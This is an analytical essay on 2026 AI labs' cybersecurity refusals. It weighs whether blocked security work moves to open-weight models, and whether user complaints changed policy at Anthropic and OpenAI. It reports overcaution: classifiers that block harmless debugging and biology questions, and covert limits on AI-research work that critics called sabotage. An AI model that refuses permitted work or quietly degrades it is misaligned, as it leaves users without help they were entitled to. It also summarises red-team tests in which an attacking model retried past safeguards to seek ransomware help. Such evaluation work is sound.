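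The balance between attackers and defenders is different for compiled programs. Reverse engineering them used to require scarce experts, and Anthropic's results on Windows suggest that the strongest models have removed much of that obstacle. Most organisations can't fix flaws in commercial products themselves, so they lose less when a model refuses to help find them. Professional testers and bug hunters lose the most, but a lab can verify who they are and then help them.

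Withholding a model makes the most difference when it comes to writing exploits. Mythos 5.1 was far better at this than Opus 5, and open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. The ability to turn a newly found flaw into a reliable attack on a browser used by millions is worth keeping from the public for six months, as long as defenders use the time.

The same argument does not cover the developer's script for her faulty login page. Bypassing one login is far easier than breaking into a modern browser, and Anthropic found that small, weak models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. An attacker can get a similar script from a downloaded model, so refusing her request mainly leaves her unsure whether her repair worked. A lab would still need a way to tell simple exploits from difficult ones, and would sometimes misjudge them.

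Any restriction that relies on the lag should also expire as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic applied a similar rule in July, when it wanted Fable 5 to find only flaws that other widely available models could find. It could use the same test for exploits by checking every few months what the best open-weight model can build and how much that costs. It could start with exploits made from published Firefox fixes.

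## Whether blocked users take their business elsewhere

A security team that Fable blocks can now do much of its work on an open-weight model, so a lab could lose customers over refusals. Some professionals say that they or their colleagues have moved work because of refusals. But no spending or revenue figures from 2026 link a change in any lab's market share to its cyber refusals.

### What would count as evidence

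Suppose a lab tightens its cyber rules in March and its business sales fall in April. The rules could have caused the fall, but a rival's new model could have caused it just as easily. An analyst could check by comparing the lab's security customers with its other customers, because a better rival would attract both groups, while a block on exploits mainly affects security customers. If security teams cut their spending by 10% while everyone else spent 5% more, the 15-point gap would be good evidence that the rules drove business away. The evidence would be stronger if security teams' spending recovered after the lab relaxed the rules.

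Many users also switch models but remain Anthropic customers. The developer with the faulty login page might keep her Claude subscription and use GLM only for the script that Claude won't write. Anthropic would lose a little usage, but its number of paying customers would stay the same. She might also move from Fable to Opus 5, which has looser cyber safeguards and costs less. Anthropic would then earn less from her.

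### What professionals say

In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quoted Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions, which include blocks on biology as well as cybersecurity. Perla can see what many customers do, but he gave no figures, and his company benefits when customers spread their work across several labs.

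Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat and founded a conference on offensive AI, made a stronger claim in July. He argued that the labs' inconsistent limits push serious researchers towards models such as GLM, which they can run on their own machines without anybody's approval. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) repeats his account under a headline claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic are driving researchers away. The article doesn't report how many have left or whether they cancelled their subscriptions.

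Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense finds the verification programmes infantilising, but he keeps exploit work on local systems for confidentiality. His company is therefore a weaker example of refusals driving users away than it first appears in Antipov's account, where it comes straight after the claim that some teams turn to local models when a cloud service refuses them again.

In the two best-documented cases, Hugging Face and Herman Õunapuu switched to open-weight models after Claude blocked their work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, and Õunapuu used GLM 5.3 to test his own service. Refusals can therefore send a particular job elsewhere, but neither case shows how often that happens or how much money the labs lose.

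### What business spending shows

Ramp, a corporate card and spending management company, publishes the most regular figures, a monthly estimate of the share of American businesses that pay each AI company. Its data covers more than 70,000 businesses, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (roughly, "OpenAI pulls ahead of Anthropic among business users"). The data overrepresents technology companies and omits large companies that manage their spending through other providers.

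| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Relevant events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Fable 5 launches on 9 June and goes offline on 12 June |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Fable returns with a stricter classifier; GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 launch |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Both labs announce price cuts |
| September | About 43.7% | About 40.6% | Fable 5.1 launches with fewer cyber blocks |
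| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic expands verified access |

The May figures come from Сизов and the September ones from subtracting the changes Ramp reported for October.

Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. This is almost no evidence about the effect of Fable's refusals, because customers could use the model for only about three days before the export-control outage. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so a business could lose Fable and still count as a customer. But Anthropic's revenue growth did suffer in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

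Fable was back for all of July with a classifier that flagged harmless debugging more often, and Anthropic gained another 1.1 points. But Fable sold poorly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens (the small pieces of text by which labs measure and charge for usage) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable's share of spending had stalled by late August.

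Fable's slow uptake may not support the complainants, because Ramp attributes it to price. Fable cost about twice as much as Sol. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, also blamed the requirement that Anthropic keep Fable customers' data, which he said regulators had imposed. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, overtook Fable in business spending within weeks of its launch in late July, so that money stayed with Anthropic. Opus 5 was cheaper and had looser cyber classifiers. Either difference could have attracted customers, and the spending data can't separate their effects.

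Anthropic relaxed Fable's safeguards on 1 September, but its share hardly moved that month, while OpenAI's rose by about 0.8 points. If refusals had been keeping many businesses away, Anthropic's share should have grown. Anthropic gained 1.1 points in October, which could be a delayed response. But the September release also brought a better model, new privacy protections for businesses and a 75% cut in the price of reusing information that Claude had already processed, any of which might have won customers. OpenAI was also competing for the same customers.

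Falling prices also make spending harder to interpret. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on tokens grew by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October. The average price of a million tokens had fallen by 21% over the previous month, so usage could have risen a lot even though spending grew slowly.

Earlier episodes are no clearer. OpenAI's adoption rate fell by 1.5% in February, when it began sending some Codex users to a weaker model. This was the largest monthly drop that Ramp had recorded for any AI company. The timing is consistent with rerouted users leaving, but OpenAI was already losing ground to a strong competitor. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* shows that Anthropic had grown from one in 25 businesses to nearly one in four within a year. Anthropic's share then rose from 24.4% in February to 41% in May, even though customers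 complained in April that Opus 4.7 blocked ordinary programming.

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two labs' models as "minimal", so large numbers of angry customers could have left quickly. They didn't, which is some evidence that refusals were not a decisive problem for most businesses, though it is only weak evidence about security teams.

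### Whether customers are moving to open-weight models

Ramp also tracks platforms that give businesses access to many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using such platforms grew from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. The share rose by roughly a quarter of a percentage point per month throughout and did not jump when Fable came back with its stricter classifier.

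Most of these businesses have added a supplier without dropping the old ones. In June, 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median business that pays for AI. Ramp suggests that cheaper models let them do more with AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* adds that the platforms also sell closed models, so the true share using open-weight models is probably lower.

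Ramp's measure could also be too low for security work. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and a team that does this doesn't pay a platform for access. The people most worried about confidentiality are the most likely to do this, so the data probably misses many of the moves Thompson describes.

OpenRouter, one of the best-known of these platforms, ranks models by how much its customers use them. The rankings leave out everything customers send directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Much of the traffic also goes to models that cost a small fraction of Fable's price, which makes it hard to identify customers who left because of a refusal.

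### Why a real loss could be invisible

Suppose that 2% of the businesses paying Anthropic do mainly security work, and that a quarter of them cancel in one month. That would be a dramatic walkout for the security industry, but Anthropic would lose only 0.5% of its business customers, which would lower a share of 43.8% by about 0.2 points. The share's monthly changes from June to October ranged from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of 1.4, so the loss would be hard to notice.

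The loss would be even harder to see if those businesses kept their subscriptions and moved only their security work. Ramp recently began dividing AI spending by department, which could eventually make the right comparison possible. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify and customer service for 13.3%. Ramp has not published a figure for security teams.

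The market's growth also hides lost customers, because a lab can drive away an entire profession and still report record sales. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from an investor in Anthropic, puts businesses' spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the size of the whole market a year earlier.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Losing 1% of its revenue to refusals would have cost Anthropic $168 million. Price cuts alone reduced the company's revenue growth by about $600 million, according to *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report.

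Mowshowitz considers 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company struggled against OpenAI during the quarter. He points to Fable's data retention, users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. He does not list refusals, although they may be part of why people disliked Opus 4.7.

### What Anthropic told investors

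Companies that plan to sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, does this at unusual length. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. These warnings describe what could happen, so they are weak evidence that customers have already left.

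Several of the warnings are about losing customers because of government actions. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra contractual protection. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports a broader warning that government actions and attitudes could reduce revenue and disrupt the business.

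That dispute is also the clearest case of a customer leaving over Anthropic's restrictions. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned conditions on a government contract rather than blocked security requests, but it shows that a lab can lose a very large customer over a usage restriction.

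The filing also discusses the data-retention problem with Fable. Anthropic keeps this data partly to detect attacks, so the retention rule is also a security safeguard. The evidence that this rule deterred businesses is stronger than the evidence that refusals did, because both Kharazian and Mowshowitz name the rule as a reason for weak results. A company with confidential code may reject a model over data retention even if the model has never refused its requests.

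Two other disclosures explain why Anthropic might worry about dissatisfied customers before it can measure any loss of business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It could therefore lose sales by delaying a release until the safeguards work better, or by releasing a model with safeguards that block too much.

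### Rivals that offer fewer restrictions

If refusals mattered a lot to buyers, competitors would have a reason to advertise that their models refuse less. OpenAI has done this in a limited way with its more permissive Cyber models. But it offers them only to customers it has approved, so a blocked user who switches from Anthropic to OpenAI may have to apply for access there too.

Open-weight models get their reputation for permissiveness partly from what other companies say about them. IBM, for example, describes GLM-5.2 as "making waves without guardrails". Hugging Face's account of its investigation also publicized GLM, and it may influence security professionals more than a slogan would, because it showed that the model can do the job.

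SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has recently gained business customers faster than either of the larger labs. Its share in Ramp's data rose from 4% in July, when Ramp still listed it as xAI, to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes the growth to its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its large supply of computing power. He doesn't mention looser cyber rules, so the growth is not evidence that customers want them.

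### Why a small group could still matter

Business spending on AI is so concentrated that losing a few customers could hurt a lab. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Most are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. In October, the median company in this group spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median business overall. A lab could lose thousands of small customers with little effect on its income, but a handful of the largest might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

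Security professionals can also influence other people's spending. A company's security team often has a say in which AI services its colleagues may use, and a team locked out during an emergency may argue for a different supplier. Routing companies like Perla's have similar influence. If one changes its default model, all of its customers' requests may go to another lab, including those from customers who were never refused.

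Moving one task to another model also makes it easier to move others. A team that sets up GLM to analyse one attack has already paid for the servers, checked the model's security and learned how to use it. It can then give GLM other work, such as routine programming, that Claude would never have refused. Cisco's Talos group advises security teams to prepare such an alternative before they need it. Teams that do will have less reason to put up with the next stricter classifier.

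When security work moves to downloaded models, labs lose information as well as money. Anthropic and OpenAI watch their own traffic for signs of new attacks, and they learn from honest users which blocks are mistaken. Once a researcher moves to a private server, neither company can see the work or find out that a particular refusal caused the move.

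## Whether complaints have changed lab policy

Labs changed several of the things that users complained about in 2026, but any of several other pressures in the same months could explain those changes. Anthropic had already promised to refine its classifiers and was preparing to sell shares, a new OpenAI model was expected, and US officials had shown that they could force a lab to take a model offline.

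### What a lab can concede

A lab that wanted to satisfy the developer with the faulty login page could offer her four things, some of which would help attackers more than others.

| Concession | What she would get | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Fable repairs her login page without a mistaken block | None, if the classifier has become more accurate |
| More notice | A message that an older model wrote the answer | Small, because attackers also learn when they have triggered a block |
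| Access for selected users | Her script, once the lab has approved her | Some loss, limited by identity checks and monitoring |
| A looser rule for everyone | Her script, with no application | A loss for that task, unless attackers can already get the same help elsewhere |

A lab can reduce blocks by training a classifier to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or by making the existing classifier less sensitive, which lets more harmful requests through. Users would notice the same improvement either way, so a published drop in blocks doesn't show whether protection has suffered. To find out, the lab also has to test how many harmful requests the classifier still catches.

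### June: Anthropic makes hidden limits visible

The year's fastest reversal concerned Fable 5's hidden limits on work to develop advanced AI. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics found the policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card within hours of the 9 June launch. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

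The company had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so few of the critics can have encountered them in their own work. The critics objected that the company had concealed the limits. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called this "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The critics also included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and a former employee who had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist.

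Complaints almost certainly caused this change. Anthropic had defended the hidden limits in the system card, then dropped them a day later without any new technical finding. In its explanation to developers, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company acknowledged that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

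The critics had advantages that the Cursor customers lacked in April. They could prove their point with Anthropic's own document, so nobody had to reproduce a fault or guess at its cause. Many of the critics were well known, and Anthropic could meet their main demand without letting anybody do more with the model.

Anthropic kept the restriction but said that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. Fable went offline on 12 June, so most customers probably could not see the difference until July. Anthropic had warned that visible limits might cause more mistaken blocks, so this concession to people who wanted openness could have made things worse for people who wanted fewer interruptions.

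### February to July: OpenAI adds notices

OpenAI also responded to complaints by promising in February to add notices about model switches to Codex. According to Vaughan, Codex had these notices by the end of April.

The complaints probably prompted the notices, or at least hurried them, since OpenAI launched the model without notices and announced them to customers who had already lost access. OpenAI may have intended to add them anyway. Some users also attributed part of the February trouble to a bug that flagged accounts by mistake, which OpenAI soon fixed. The fix is weak evidence that complaints can change policy, because fixing such a bug restores the policy the company meant to have.

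The rules behind the notices changed much less. In February, an angry customer in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's warning that it might temporarily withdraw API access if suspicious activity passed a threshold. OpenAI still uses nearly the same words in its guidance for programmers, which now covers GPT-6 Cyber. Users kept complaining about mistaken blocks. One reported that OpenAI's system flagged authorised defensive work on 11 July, and according to Vaughan, the official remedy was still to apply for Trusted Access.

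### August: the biology comparison

On 7 August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. The update is a useful comparison because Anthropic explained the change in detail and the government's export controls had not been about biology.

Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because, it said, the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. After the launch, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and what to allow, to describe harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

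Asking Fable to interpret a blood test should now rarely trigger a fallback, and doctors can get more help with clinical questions. Professional researchers gained much less, because Fable still blocks work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic offers those researchers verified access instead.

This is the clearest example of a lab reducing errors without loosening its rule. Protection may not have fallen, but a check that the classifier "generally" catches harmful requests could miss a small loss. The drop in errors was also large partly because of the starting point, since a filter that blocks nearly every question on a subject has more obvious mistakes to correct than a narrower one.

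Users' annoyance at the biology blocks may have sped up Anthropic's response, but the company had started working on the problem before it could have received many complaints. On launch day, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Goldman that the company knew the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first and was already working on improvements. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

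### July to September: a looser rule on finding flaws

The most important cybersecurity change reached Fable's users on 1 September. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly's post for the software company Waxell, specifies that the figure is for sessions in Claude Code. It may not apply to people who use Fable in a chat window or through their own software.

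ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. But it also quotes Anthropic's explanation that the fall was "in part" due to Fable now being allowed to look for vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic had deliberately blocked many of those searches under the July rules, so some of the blocks that disappeared had not been classifier mistakes.

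The 60% reduction therefore comes from both a looser rule and fewer errors, and the share due to each depends on how many of the earlier interventions stopped searches of source code. Suppose Fable 5 intervened 100 times, and 30 of those interventions stopped such searches. If Fable 5.1 allows all 30, the classifier has to eliminate 30 of the other 70 interventions to reach a 60% reduction. If 50 of the 100 stopped such searches, it has to eliminate only 10 of the other 50, and most of the improvement comes from the new rule.

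Anthropic measured fewer blocks on source-code searches. It also measured fewer on purely defensive work, which it had never meant to block.

Anthropic had introduced the new rule five weeks earlier, with Opus 5 on 24 July. In that model's system card, it argued that finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software, and that professional engineers and hobbyists who can do it will introduce fewer new flaws. The company had already written in its early July framework that it wanted defenders to be able to scan their code. Neither explanation mentions complaints, although the framework asked for criticism and gave a contact address.

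Anthropic's test results suggest another reason the company could accept the risk of letting Fable search for software flaws while still blocking it from exploiting them. In one test, models looked for flaws in open-source programs and then tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model, found a flaw in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so blocking Fable from searching would have done little to stop an attacker who could use Opus 5 instead. The two models differed much more at exploitation, where Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution in 17 cases and Opus 5 in four.

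This reasoning is partly circular, since an attacker could use Opus 5 for such searches only because Anthropic had decided in July to allow them. But open-weight models could also find many flaws in source code, which made the July decision easier to defend.

Anthropic also checked whether Opus 5's looser safeguards were easier to break. It gave an attacking model up to 400 calls to Opus 5 per task, told it whenever the safeguards blocked a request, and let it go back and try another route. The tasks included encrypting a victim's files and stealing data. Opus 5 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Among the outside testers, Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker also failed at every task.

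These tests are good evidence that the new permission did not give attackers a way to get help with ransomware or data theft. They can't measure how much the permission helps attackers, because a search of source code no longer counts as a failure. Someone who uses Fable to find a flaw can still turn to another model that will write the exploit.

### October and November: wider access and fewer blocks

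Anthropic opened Mythos to more verified users on 6 October. It had announced the plan on 21 August, saying its goal had always been to give the benefits of its strongest models to as many defenders as it safely could. It also promised approved users fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet. Some complainants got what they wanted, but they had to apply for it, and individuals still cannot apply for exploit development.

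Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early tests across Claude Code and two other Anthropic products, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. According to Pogorelec, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

By those three figures, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, assuming that cybersecurity and biology accounted for all of them. Only that mix produces an overall fall of 55%. The true share could differ because Anthropic rounded the numbers and also blocks other subjects. But once the August update had removed most of the biology fallbacks, cybersecurity was the obvious next place for Anthropic to look, whether or not anyone complained.

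Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16 cybersecurity blocks for every 100 that occurred with Fable 5. Anthropic measured the September cut per session in Claude Code and the November cut across several products, so 16 is only a rough estimate. A customer who was often blocked in June would still see a large improvement.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the November fall probably came from fewer errors, a narrower safety margin, or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, protection against the blocked tasks has not weakened much.

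An unchanged rule can also protect less as the model behind it improves. Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, about 150 more than Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off (81.3%). An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. In September, Anthropic could argue that its strongest model found no more flaws than its cheaper one. By November that argument was weaker, and permission to search source code was more useful to both defenders and attackers than it had been in September.

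OpenAI has made no similar concession to ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest general model. The model keeps its standard safeguards even for people with Blue, the lower tier of verified access. Google doesn't publish a list of permitted security tasks, so outsiders have no baseline for judging whether Gemini 4's rules are looser than those of earlier models.

### When labs tightened despite complaints

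Labs have tightened their rules several times while users were complaining, which suggests that complaints don't usually determine policy. Three weeks after Fable's launch, Anthropic added a new classifier even though it already knew that users found the safeguards too broad. The classifier settled Anthropic's dispute with the government, but it also flagged harmless debugging more often.

The Opus models also became stricter over the year. Anthropic introduced cyber blocks with Opus 4.7 in April, and many users complained. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful cyber requests as Fable 5's, and far more than the classifiers on earlier non-Fable models. SecurityWeek noted that Opus 5 was less restrictive than Fable 5. A programmer who switched from Fable to Opus 5 therefore met fewer blocks, but a penetration tester who upgraded from an older Opus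 model could meet more.

Fable 5.1 was also stricter in one respect, because Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin to account for its greater capabilities. The company advised security professionals to apply for verified access to Opus 5 if Fable refused their requests.

OpenAI narrowed access to Red, its tier for exploit development, by no longer accepting applications from individuals. But after researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too much, OpenAI released a successor that completed far more of the advanced requests in the company's test. This is the best evidence that complaints affected what a cyber model will do, though the change benefits only users OpenAI has vetted.

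### Which causes fit the changes

| Change | Best-supported cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notices in Codex, by April | Probably complaints | OpenAI announced them after users lost access without warning |
| Visible limits on AI development, June | Complaints | Anthropic reversed a policy it had just defended, and apologised |
| Source-code searches, July and September | A new judgement about who benefits | Anthropic stated the aim in early July, and Opus 5 found as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 |
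| Fewer biology fallbacks, August | Planned improvement | Anthropic promised it on launch day |
| Wider verified access, October | Planned expansion | Anthropic announced it six weeks earlier |
| Fewer cyber blocks, November | Unclear | The main prohibitions stayed the same |

The timing of the cybersecurity changes suggests that they were planned rather than made in response to any particular complaint. Anthropic loosened its public cyber safeguards on 24 July, 1 September and 9 November, each time on the day it released a new model. The June reversal came a day after the criticism, but customers who complained about Fable's cyber blocks in June waited until September for a version that blocked less. Anthropic could have acted sooner without releasing a new model, since its August biology update changed the classifier on a model already in use. It may have hesitated to relax the cyber safeguards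 on a model that the government had only just allowed back, but it has not said so.

However, a plan to reduce errors can be a response to users. Penn's promise on launch day shows that Anthropic expected people to object. Complaints also give engineers examples for training classifiers, such as a blocked configuration change that the company may not have thought of. This influence would not show in the dates, and could be larger than that of any public outcry.

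Competition probably influenced the contents of the September release, which also cut the price and responded to businesses' objection to Fable's data retention. Axios concluded that Anthropic was doing a lot to retain customers and that the fall in interventions addressed a major criticism from developers. OpenAI's Astra was expected at the time. The effects of complaints and competition are hard to separate here, because labs worry more about annoyed customers when a good alternative is about to appear.

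The coming share sale explains less. Anthropic had filed confidentially about a week before it launched Fable, so the sale was already planned during every change from June onwards. It gave the company a reason to avoid both a scandal over hidden limits and another government shutdown, but it can't explain why Anthropic opened source-code searches to everyone and kept exploits closed.

Government pressure best explains the tightening at the end of June, but afterwards it was less clear which way the government was pushing. Officials' earlier alarm did not stop Anthropic from loosening the rule on source code only 24 days after the government lifted its controls. In July, David Sacks criticised guardrails that had hindered Hugging Face's investigation, and in August five senators sent a letter warning against overcorrection. The letter came too late to explain the rule for Opus 5, but it may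 have made Anthropic more confident about extending the rule to Fable.

Security professionals' strongest complaint was that they needed working exploits, but Anthropic continued to limit exploit development to users it had approved through all three releases. The developer with the login page still can't get her script from Fable. The labs conceded most readily when they could correct a mistake or explain a block.
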